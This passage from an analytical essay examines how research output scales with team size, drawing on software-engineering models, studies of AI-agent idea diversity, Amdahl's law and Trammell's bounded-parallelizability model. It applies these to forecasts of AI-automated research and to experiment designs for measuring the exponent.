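Paper counts also treat different kinds of work as equal. Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of the earlier work it built on, while large teams more often extended recent ideas. Paper counts could therefore fail to show that the kind of progress changes as teams grow.

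AI research has followed the general trend towards larger teams. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 well-cited preprints, and found that the average number of authors had risen. Harrison attributes the rise to the growing background knowledge each new result requires, which a larger team has to divide among its members. A commenter replied that students now have to publish more papers and may simply share authorship more often. Even if Harrison is right, the trend is better evidence about β than about λ, because it concerns how much research effort a discovery takes now compared with decades ago. It does not show what would happen if a field doubled its researchers this year.

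### Team size in software projects

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training from the people who would otherwise be doing the work, and some tasks can't be divided. The number of pairs of people who may need to talk to each other also grows faster than the team, from 45 pairs in a team of 10 to 190 in a team of 20.

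Brooks's law implies a negative exponent, but only for a late project and over the weeks or months before newcomers become useful. λ describes how much a team of a given size can do once everyone is working. Using Brooks's law directly in a forecast would therefore make the temporary slowdown from training newcomers permanent.

Studies of open-source software disagree about whether developers produce more or less each as teams grow. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output rose with the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much, which seems to contradict Brooks. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 contributors and found that output per developer fell as teams grew.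 It fell faster in projects where the number of developers editing each other's files rose faster.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that developers choose when to contribute. Before a release, for example, more people take part and each does more, so activity and team size rise together even if neither causes the other. Both studies also count changes to the code, which can range from a corrected spelling to a new feature.

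Models for planning commercial projects come closer to what λ describes, because they estimate how many more people a company needs to finish the same project sooner. One of the best known is COCOMO II (2000), which Barry Boehm and colleagues built from data on 161 projects and expert judgement. It estimates that finishing in 85 per cent of the normal time takes 14 per cent more total labour, and finishing in 75 per cent takes 43 per cent more. The average team must therefore be 1.34 times its normal size in the first case and 1.91 times in the second. These figures imply an exponent of 0.55 for the increase from normal size to 1.34 times, and 0.36 for the further increase to 1.91 times.

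An older model by Lawrence Putnam (1978) predicts a much larger penalty. In Putnam's equation, the total labour for a given program rises with the fourth power of the speed-up. Finishing in half the time would take 16 times the labour, and therefore a team 32 times as large, which gives an exponent of 0.2. Cutting the schedule to 75 per cent of normal would take about three times the normal labour, compared with 1.43 times in COCOMO II.

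Some of the forecasters' lower values may come from these models. A participant in one discussion of AI timelines used 0.4 as the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. But a software project has a specification, and all its main parts have to work together by a deadline. Researchers can pursue several approaches at once and drop the ones that fail, which should make extra people more useful. However, they know less in advance about which tasks will matter, which makes the work harder to divide.

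## Why human estimates may not apply to copies of an AI

All of these estimates describe people, but forecasters apply them mainly to copies of AI models. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, adds human and AI coders together and applies one exponent to the total. When a reader suggested that AI systems might coordinate better than people, the project's forecasters agreed that the two kinds of labour should ideally have different penalties. Either penalty could be larger, because copies share information more easily than people do but also tend to have the same ideas.

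### A one-off gain or a different exponent

An AI team could outperform a human team of the same size in two ways. Suppose the pace of research is k·N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and k covers everything that speeds up research by the same factor at every team size. Better coordination might raise k, a one-off gain, or λ, which increases the gain from every further doubling of the team. The table compares a threefold one-off gain with a rise in λ from 0.6 to 0.7, with each figure relative to one researcher with k = 1.

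| Researchers | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, threefold gain | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 189 | 126 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,162 |
| 10,000,000 | 15,849 | 47,547 | 79,433 |

The one-off gain raises the pace of progress more than the higher λ does until the team has about 59,000 researchers. With the one-off gain, doubling the team still multiplies the pace by 1.52, compared with 1.62 under the higher λ. In a software intelligence explosion, a one-off gain would therefore raise the initial jump in pace, while a higher λ would also make all later additions of AI labour speed up progress more. Distinguishing the two requires measurements at several team sizes, not just a comparison of one AI team with one human team.

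### Copies start with the same knowledge

New AI copies would not need the onboarding that slows a growing human team. Trammell notes that they can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and the same context (the text it is working from). They can also share all their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how well researchers work in parallel, but thinks there would still be a limit.

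Skipping the training period lets a company expand almost immediately, but it has little effect on λ, which describes a team whose members are already up to speed. Keeping up with colleagues' results takes time continually, and this can affect λ. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who can advance their field only once they know its latest result. At each step, one researcher makes an advance if up to date and otherwise catches up. Every advance leaves all the others out of date. A community of N researchers needs roughly √N steps for each advance, and it takes N steps in a given time, so its pace is proportional to √N. Catching up alone can therefore produce a λ of 0.5.

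If copies could catch up ten times as fast, the pace of a large team in this model would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, but λ would stay at 0.5. The pace would become proportional to N only if catching up took almost no time. AI agents still take longer than that, because they have to read each other's results and can hold only a limited amount of text at once.

Sharing notes doesn't stop agents from choosing the same task either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes and results while working on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the duplicates didn't improve the best score. The notes already contained a claim on the second feature, but one agent hadn't checked them since it appeared. The proposed remedy is an adviser that assigns each agent a direction.

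Sharing results can still help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train smaller models out of faults such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). On sycophancy, a team with a shared forum achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement, while a team without one achieved 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and both teams had five agents, so the comparison cannot show whether the forum changed k or λ.

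Trammell adds that AI copies will presumably not leave to found competing companies. Rival companies don't share results, so they repeat each other's experiments, and in some growth models, avoiding this would speed up technological progress enormously. But today's AI companies would still compete, each with its own copies. The duplication between them depends mainly on how many companies there are, so fewer new rivals looks more like a one-off gain than a higher λ.

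### Talent dilution

A growing field may have to hire less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research tripled. They inferred ability from earnings. For example, people who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Most of the estimated fall came from the expansion of college education.

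In a workforce of fixed size, these figures mean that tripling the number of researchers raises their total ability by only 53 per cent, an exponent of 0.39 before accounting for duplicated work. Identical copies avoid this problem, since the thousandth is as able as the first. A participant in an online discussion of one forecast illustrated this with an imaginary machine that copies a talented engineer. Every copy would be as good as the original, whereas each additional hire would tend to be worse. A critic accepted that the first few copies would add roughly proportional output, but argued that a large company staffed entirely by them would entrench one person's blind spots.

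Dilution would justify raising λ for AI only if the human value of λ already included dilution. Forecasters chose their values largely by judgement, and Greenblatt's estimate of the growth in researchers already adjusts for quality. Ekerdt and Wu don't estimate λ. In their equation, doubling the total ability of researchers doubles the pace of progress, so their correction changes the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. The correction multiplies the ratio λ/β by 1.85, which would raise the figure for the American economy from 0.32 to about 0.59. This makes acceleration more likely in a forecast that takes its returns from human history, even if λ stays the same.

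### A hundred Einsteins

The main reason to expect a larger penalty for AI is that copies of one model approach problems in similar ways. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Even if every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, they would still have much the same biases.

To see how this would affect λ, suppose each researcher tries one idea, picked at random from a pool of equally likely ideas. The pool has 1,000 ideas for a varied team and 100 for a team of similar copies.

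| Researchers | Different ideas, pool of 1,000 | Local exponent | Different ideas, pool of 100 | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 63 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.58 | 100 | 0.00 |

The two teams are almost equally good with ten researchers, but with a thousand, the similar copies have run out of ideas while the varied team still gains from growing. Similarity among copies therefore lowers the exponent more as the team grows, and an experiment with five or ten agents could easily miss this effect.

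*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) provides data that fit this calculation fairly well. With ordinary prompts, 150 AI answers to the same research problem contained on average 86 to 98 different solutions, which came from only seven or eight fields of knowledge. If all solutions were equally likely, those counts would imply a local exponent of 0.5 to 0.6. But some solutions come up far more often than others, which leaves many rare ones for additional copies to find. The answers were independent, whereas members of a team could tell each other what they had already tried.

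### How similar the ideas are

The effect on λ depends on whether AI copies repeat each other more than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan extracted the main idea from each of 11,683 published papers. They then gave nine language models summaries of the earlier work behind each paper and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of research motivated 12 per cent of the human ideas and 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas. Human authors more often replaced or separated one part of an existing method. These percentages don't measure duplication, because two ideas of the same type can still be quite different. Extra reasoning made ideas narrower in both models tested, and in one it raised the share of ideas that connected separate lines of research from 50 to 71 per cent.

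Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI research ideas with human papers from the same 155 research areas. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between texts. The average was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5 per cent lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the ideas closest to one another, with an average distance of 0.518. An average distance doesn't show how many ideas are near-duplicates, and those matter most for the parallelism penalty.

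Such measurements can also exaggerate how alike AI answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found more than two groups on each of 12 topics. Much of the measured similarity arose because all the answers responded to the same prompt, although some remained after allowing for this. The original test also had no human answers for comparison. Tang and Yang used human papers from the same research area, so their result is less vulnerable to this criticism.

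Copies of a model also diverge as they work, because each builds on its own earlier results. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports eight runs of one model on the same task from the same starting point. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and much more computing time did not close the gaps. A company that ran all eight and kept the best result would gain from the extra copies even if they never communicated. But each run spent long periods refining one approach, so the gain would come mostly from the chance that one of them would start with a better approach.

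Copies may also converge because they have found what works. In the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those for reducing power-seeking used preference optimisation. Yet across ten faults, the breadth of the ideas did not correlate with the improvement, and on two faults the agents switched techniques when another one performed better. In machine learning research, by contrast, *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. But those agents had different designs, which may have affected their results in other ways. Neither comparison varied the number of copies, and similarity would do the most damage in much larger teams.

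### Mixing models and prompts

A company could try to avoid repetition by using several models. Tang and Yang found an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models, which closes only about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also found that ideas from two models by different companies resembled each other more than either set resembled the human ideas, even though all three sets started from the same earlier work.

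In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues had teams of agents discuss 20 machine learning topics and write research proposals. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of different proposals in a set. Fifty proposals on one topic scored 3.09 on average when each came from a team of three, and 3.32 when each came from a team of seven. These scores measure variety across the proposals of many separate teams, so they don't show how many ideas a single team of seven could pursue at once.

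Mixing models from three companies raised the score by 34 per cent in teams whose members played senior experts from different fields. For teams of equals playing first-year doctoral students, the score fell by 4 per cent in one comparison and rose by about 24 per cent in another. The second comparison is more reliable because it covered all 20 topics instead of five and used 50 proposals per topic instead of 25. Smaller sets of proposals tend to score lower. Having agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's, a common remedy in human brainstorming, did not reliably help. When this was the only change, the score of teams playing senior researchers fell from 3.13 to 2.67.

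Different models can also catch more of each other's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared about 500,000 groups of models on ten sets of test questions. Among groups of equal ability, the more varied ones gave fewer wrong majority answers, though the correlation was only −0.21. A team of copies could therefore accept a false result that a different model would have questioned, and then build on it.

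Even if mixing models helped a lot, the benefit would be limited, because there are only a few leading models and a company could run thousands of copies of each. If a second model doubled the pool of ideas, the team could double in size before its members repeated each other as much as before. Beyond that size, the penalty would keep getting worse.

Prompts can increase variety, but their effects are hard to predict. In tests on product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that telling an AI to make ideas bolder greatly reduced their variety. Ideas were much more varied when people chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution, and most varied when people worked without AI. In the experiment with 150 answers, asking for analogies from other fields widened the range of solutions. Rewording the prompt had little effect on the preference for connecting existing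 research that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but that models from different companies still converge.

Variety at the start may not last, either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of five agents a different idea from a human researcher, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the results did not improve. Rejecting proposals that another AI judged too familiar was more effective. It raised the novelty score of the winning method from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, without lowering the test scores the agents were trying to improve.

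Trammell thinks that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human teams, because developers can retrain a model in ways that aren't possible with a human brain. Copies that had learned from different experience might have a smaller parallelism penalty than people. Most of the evidence so far is about what prompts can do with existing models, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Competing for the same chips

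Human researchers share a limited supply of experiment compute, but AI researchers also need chips to run on. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and uses 10 per cent of them to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 applied to labour and compute together, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by 19 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if the extra researchers took no chips from experiments. If the researchers instead use 40 per cent of the chips, doubling their number cuts experiment compute by two thirds and lowers the pace by 11 per cent.

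An observer could again mistake this shortage of compute for crowding, even though λ hasn't changed. Human companies similarly have to choose between spending on salaries and on chips. A sensible company would stop adding copies before progress slowed, and better software would let it run the same copies on fewer chips. Competition for chips therefore makes it useful to record how a company divides its computing power, but it gives little reason to assume a lower λ for AI.

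### Growing faster than their organisations

Human research expanded slowly enough for journals, specialist fields and large laboratories to develop alongside it. Estimates from long historical records include the benefit of those changes. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold in a few years, the methods for dividing and combining their work may not keep up. Something similar happened on a small scale when Soviet mathematicians arrived in America faster than universities added posts. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them, and that automation could reverse this. The exponent during a sudden expansion would then be lower than the historical one.

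Changing how AI copies work together mostly means changing software. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents work on one project, are an early example. A company could test several arrangements in a day, whereas a university would need years to reorganise its departments. Trammell replies that finding better ways to organise AI researchers is itself a research problem, so adding copies speeds it up only to the extent that the copies can already work in parallel.

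## What theory predicts as parallel researchers are added

The law of motion uses the same exponent for every team size. Erdil and colleagues consider the law appropriate when exponential growth in research input should eventually lead to exponential growth in technology. That condition concerns steady growth, not a sudden jump in the number of researchers. Simple models of why each added researcher helps less mostly predict that the exponent falls as the team grows, and that it stays constant only under special conditions.

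### Choosing from the same pool of ideas

Gabrovski (2018), in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, models firms that face a limited supply of research projects and choose among them without coordinating. Researchers who pick ideas at random, as in the earlier calculation with pools of 100 and 1,000, collide in the same way. If there are only 20 ideas to find, all equally useful, each researcher misses any particular one with probability 0.95, so n researchers find on average

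20 × (1 − 0.95^n)

different ideas.

| Researchers | Different ideas found | Local exponent for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | – |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 17.4 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 19.7 | 0.17 |

Comparing only 10 researchers with 20 would give an exponent of 0.68. Extrapolating to 80 researchers with that exponent would give 33 different ideas, although only 20 exist.

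Better coordination helps, but it doesn't stop the exponent from eventually falling. If a manager gave each researcher a different idea, 20 researchers would find all 20 ideas instead of 12.8, and the exponent for the doubling from 10 to 20 would rise to 1. The next doubling would add nothing because no ideas would be left to find, whereas the uncoordinated team would still gain from it.

Difficult ideas have the opposite effect. If attempts at an idea fail half the time, a second researcher on the same idea is often useful, and the exponent for the doubling from 40 to 80 is 0.45 instead of 0.17. The same agents could therefore show a much milder penalty on a hard problem than on an easy one.

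The exponent can stay constant if the pool of ideas is endless and some are much more obvious than others. For λ = 0.6, the chance of picking an idea has to be proportional to 1/rank^1.67, so the tenth most obvious idea is picked about 46 times less often than the most obvious one. The number of different ideas then grows roughly as n^0.6, because larger teams keep reaching more obscure ones. Progress grows at the same rate only if the obscure ideas are as valuable as the obvious ones.

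### Keeping the best of many attempts

A team can also gain from repeated attempts at the same problem by keeping only the best result. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models this strategy mathematically for the US Air Force and suggests running competing projects side by side in the early, cheaper stages of development, especially when the Air Force wants a large technical advance.

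How much the extra attempts add depends on how often an attempt goes exceptionally well. The table compares two cases, both with an average gain of 2 per attempt. In the thin-tailed case, gains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so very large gains almost never happen. In the heavy-tailed case, a gain twice as large is only four times rarer.

| Independent attempts | Best gain, thin tail | Local exponent | Best gain, heavy tail | Local exponent |
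|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 17.7 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.07 | 56.1 | 0.50 |

The thousandth attempt adds almost nothing if the distribution of gains has thin tails. If the tails are heavy, the best gain grows as a power of the number of attempts, as the law of motion assumes. For the exponent to be 0.6, a gain twice as large would have to be about 3.2 times rarer.

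The shape of the distribution also affects how many attempts are worth paying for. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) used a "dartboard experiment" to study projects with skewed payoffs and found that cheaper attempts justify making more of them. Halving the cost of an attempt quadruples the number worth making in the heavy-tailed case above and nearly doubles it in the thin-tailed case.

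Both cases assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be. If half the variation in the thin-tailed case came from luck that all copies shared, the best of 100 attempts would yield 3.8 instead of 4.5. The team also has to identify the best attempt, which can take as much experiment compute as producing it.

Heavy tails cannot continue forever on a task with a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50 per cent efficiency, more attempts can at most double it. They describe a similar limit when AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and researchers cut one's use a hundredfold, the total falls by only about half. A large team could reach either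 limit even if its members never duplicated any work.

### Steps that have to wait

Some research steps can't start until others finish. Computer scientists describe the effect of such steps with Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how the undivided part of a program limits the gain from more processors. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, the speed-up is

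1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.05, 16 workers finish 9.1 times as fast as one, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.80. Using that exponent for 1,000 workers gives a speed-up of 248, but Amdahl's law gives 19.6. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up cannot exceed 20 however many workers are added.

The difference is hard to see in small teams. Suppose an experimenter measures the speed-up with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 workers and fits a constant exponent. The best-fitting exponent is again 0.80, and no measurement is more than 8 per cent away from the fitted curve. If repeated runs varied by 10 or 20 per cent, the experimenter could easily miss that the exponent fell from 0.93 for the first doubling to 0.63 for the last.

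John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on a bigger problem, and that the part they can divide often grows more than the part they can't. *Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) describes intermediate cases, such as divisible work that grows with the square root of the number of processors. With s = 0.05 and 1,000 workers, the speed-up is 376 in the square-root case and 950 if the divisible work grows in proportion to the number of workers.

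Amdahl's assumption fits the forecasts better, because they predict how soon software will double, which is a fixed amount of progress. Extra researchers could still run more experiments while they wait for a slow step. But those experiments speed up the next doubling only if they produce different ideas or better results, so duplication and luck would again determine how much the experiments add.

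The share of research that has to happen in sequence probably depends on the subject. Trammell points out that a training run consists partly of calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible version of a model at once. Even a 10-trillion-parameter model with a single bit per parameter would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage they would need.

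Organising the work takes time too. *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* quotes Amdahl's view that this overhead would limit throughput even if a separate processor handled it. A manager agent could likewise hold up an AI team if the other agents had to wait for its decisions.

While people still direct the research, their decisions are another such step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats decisions that need human judgement as the part of the work that extra agents cannot speed up. In simulations where 30 per cent of decisions needed human judgement, more capable agents cut human effort per decision by more than half, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the human effort. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from data about real projects, and Liang thinks it is most likely to fail if agents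 learn during a task.

A full development cycle can also act as a waiting step, because a better algorithm produces better AI researchers only after a company has built it into a new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes further progress. If the first effect is twice as large as the second, a small extra gain can at most double with each cycle, however much research the company does. Suppose a cycle takes six months, and a year of progress at the initial pace makes further improvements 2.7 times harder. The extra gain then doubles every 16 months. Ten times the research throughput shortens this to 7.1 months, but a hundred times shortens it only to 6.1. Burtsev adds that limits on parallel work could take effect before the limit set by cycle time.

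### Trammell's limit on usable researchers

Trammell developed the idea of such a limit in a July 2026 paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Under the usual law of motion, enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once.

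Trammell calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research input is limited by either the raw research input or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining the work, whichever is scarcer. When the technology is the limit, adding researchers does not increase effective input until the technology improves.

What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast the limit rises:

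- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the limit makes no difference and the usual forecast holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates towards an explosion, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

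Adding the limit to Forethought's law gives a rough estimate of these effects. Suppose the usable number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^θ each time software doubles. When the limit applies and θ is below 1, each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(p(θ − 1/r)), so progress accelerates only if θ is above 1/r. The table uses p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, and assumes that the first doubling takes 11 days, as it would after an eightfold initial speed-up.

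| θ | Doublings of pace per doubling of software | Time for ten doublings of software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.18 | 2.3 months |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 2.9 months |
| 0.4 | 0 | 3.8 months |
| 0 | −0.12 | 5.6 months |

Even if the usable number of researchers never rose again, software would improve a thousandfold in under six months. The difference would be much larger if software could double 30 times, which would take about three months with θ = 1 and four years with θ = 0. In the short run, the initial limit matters more than its growth. A company that could use only ten times its current research labour would get an initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8, and every duration in the table would be four times as long.

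The higher the returns to research, r, the wider the range of θ over which an explosion is slower but still happens. At r = 2.5, progress accelerates with any θ above 0.4. At Forethought's median of r = 1.2, θ has to be above 0.83, so the ability to use parallel researchers would have to improve almost as fast as the software.

Historical growth rates are therefore less conclusive than in the usual model. Trammell argues that if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, an explosion on fixed inputs remains impossible. If they have improved faster, an explosion also requires the limit to rise quickly enough, and past growth does not show whether it would. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the work by saying that parallelization limits could delay or even prevent a technological singularity. Trammell concludes more cautiously that the limits may do neither,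 and that hardly anyone has studied how strict they are.

### Can faster researchers get around the limit?

In 2023, while defending the penalty in his own forecasting model, Tom Davidson argued that there could be less delay because a company could run fewer copies at higher speed. He added that a severe parallelism penalty would make this option much more valuable. Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers, for instance if each copy became more intelligent.

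Amdahl's law shows when Davidson's argument works. Suppose 5 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence, and a company can run either 1,000 copies at normal speed or 100 copies ten times as fast. The table shows the speed-up relative to one copy at normal speed.

| What the sequential 5 per cent consists of | 1,000 copies at normal speed | 100 copies, each ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 20 | 168 |
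| Half thinking, half waiting for experiments | 20 | 35 |
| Waiting for experiments | 20 | 20 |

Using faster copies is a good way around the limit if the copies mostly wait for each other to think, but it doesn't help if they mostly wait for training runs, which take just as long however fast the copies think. A participant in an online discussion of Trammell's paper made a similar distinction, expecting future AI systems to share their internal states directly instead of through text, which could solve most coordination problems but would not shorten experiments.

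Other forecasts already include limits, but for different reasons. The AI Futures Project limits the gain from coding labour because experiment compute is scarce, and Tadepalli limits the gain from AI labour because some tasks still need people. Trammell's limit could apply even with plenty of compute and no human tasks. But he doesn't estimate how many AI researchers a company could use today, and if the number is in the millions, the limit might not matter until well into an intelligence explosion. He suggests experimenting with teams of different sizes and studying which past improvements depended on earlier ones.

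### What each model predicts for larger teams

The models can give nearly the same results for small teams but different results for large ones. The table shows progress relative to one agent, with each model set to give about the same result for a team of 16. The last column assumes an exponent of 0.80 up to 32 agents and no gain from adding more.

| Agents | Constant exponent of 0.80 | 12 findable ideas | 5 per cent sequential work | At most 32 usable agents |
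|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 28 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| 256 | 84 | 12 | 19 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 248 | 12 | 20 | 16 |

At 64 agents, a constant exponent predicts roughly twice as much progress as the other models do. Those models predict totals of 15 and 16, which are too close to distinguish in most experiments, so telling them apart requires more than total progress.

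If duplication is the cause, the agents' records should contain more repeated ideas as the team grows, and assigning each agent a different idea should help most at the sizes where repeats are common but untried ideas remain. If sequential work is the cause, agents should spend a growing share of their time waiting, even if they never repeat each other. If Trammell's limit applies, gains should stop at a certain team size, and better tools for dividing the work should move this point to a larger size. None of these models predicts that a larger team makes less progress than a smaller one, so a fall in total progress would suggest that communication or conflicting changes reduce progress by more than the extra agents add.

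When a team keeps only its best attempt, the results of single agents are enough to predict how it will perform. An experimenter can run one agent many times, draw groups of 10 or 100 results at random and average the groups' best results. A real team that does no better than this average gains nothing from working together. Results vary more between repeated experiments when gains are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed example, a team at the 90th percentile achieves about 4.7 times as much as one at the 10th, whatever the team size. In the thin-tailed example with 100 attempts, the ratio is only 1.3. Where gains are heavy-tailed, an experimenter therefore needs many repeated runs at each team size to measure the exponent.

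## How an experiment can yield the exponent

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time and comparing their progress. His example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error level as fast as possible. Such an experiment could show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

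A group's final score depends on β as well as λ, because a faster group uses up the easy improvements sooner and spends the rest of its time on harder ones. Its score therefore understates how much faster it worked.

### Why the final score is not enough

Suppose the score is training speed relative to the starting speed, and one agent doubles it in the time allowed. The table shows the results of applying the law of motion to three problems that differ in β and in the exponent on team size.

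| Idea difficulty β | Exponent on team size | Score, 1 agent | Score, 4 agents | Score, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The exponent in the last row is twice the one in the first, but the scores never differ by more than 4 per cent. An experimenter who saw only final scores could not tell whether the parallelism penalty was severe and the problem got harder slowly, or the penalty was mild and the problem got harder quickly.

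### Time to a fixed target

The three problems give very different results when the experimenter measures how long each team takes to double the training speed. A team of sixteen agents takes 44 per cent as long as one agent on the first problem, 31 per cent as long on the second and 18 per cent as long on the third.

The reason follows from the law of motion, dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β). Multiplying both sides by β · S^(β−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of S^β and removes S from the right side:

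d(S^β)/dt = β · a · R^λ

If the team and its computing power stay the same, the right side is constant, so S^β rises in a straight line over time. Tadepalli integrates the same law for research input that changes over time. With constant input, a team that starts at S₀ reaches a target S₁ after

T = (S₁^β − S₀^β) / (β · a · R^λ)

Every team has the same starting point and the same target, so team size affects only R. If R^λ grows as a power of the number of agents, the time to target falls as the same power. On a log-log graph of time against team size, the points lie on a straight line whose downward slope is the exponent. β moves the line up or down but does not change its slope.

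This holds for any formula, not just the law's, in which difficulty depends only on how far the software has come. Every team then faces the same sequence of difficulties, and teams differ only in how fast they get through it. The agents must not improve during the experiment, though, because better agents would add research input that the team's size doesn't reflect. The speedrun meets this condition if the experimenter keeps the agents' model fixed, because the small model the agents train is not the one they run on.

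Trammell's experiment can supply these times without extra runs if the experimenter records each team's best result throughout the period instead of only at the end.

*ENPIRE* (2026) used a time-to-target design with robots. Teams of one, four and eight agents worked on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. Eight agents reached a perfect score in about two hours, compared with five for one agent. Each agent had its own robot, so larger teams also had more equipment.

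### Fixed or growing experiment compute

The exponent that the slope measures depends on whether experiment compute grows with the team. If experiment compute stays fixed, adding agents raises only the labour part of research input, and the slope is λα, the combined labour exponent p. If experiment compute grows in proportion to the number of agents, the slope is λ when the parallelism penalty applies to all inputs, and λα + 1 − α when it applies only to the number of researchers.

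The table shows the hours each team would need if one agent took 80 hours, with λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

| Experiment compute | Slope | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents | 256 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.3 | 53 | 35 | 23 | 15 |
| Grows with the team, penalty on all inputs | 0.6 | 35 | 15 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Grows with the team, penalty on labour alone | 0.8 | 26 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Grows with the team, no penalty | 1.0 | 20 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

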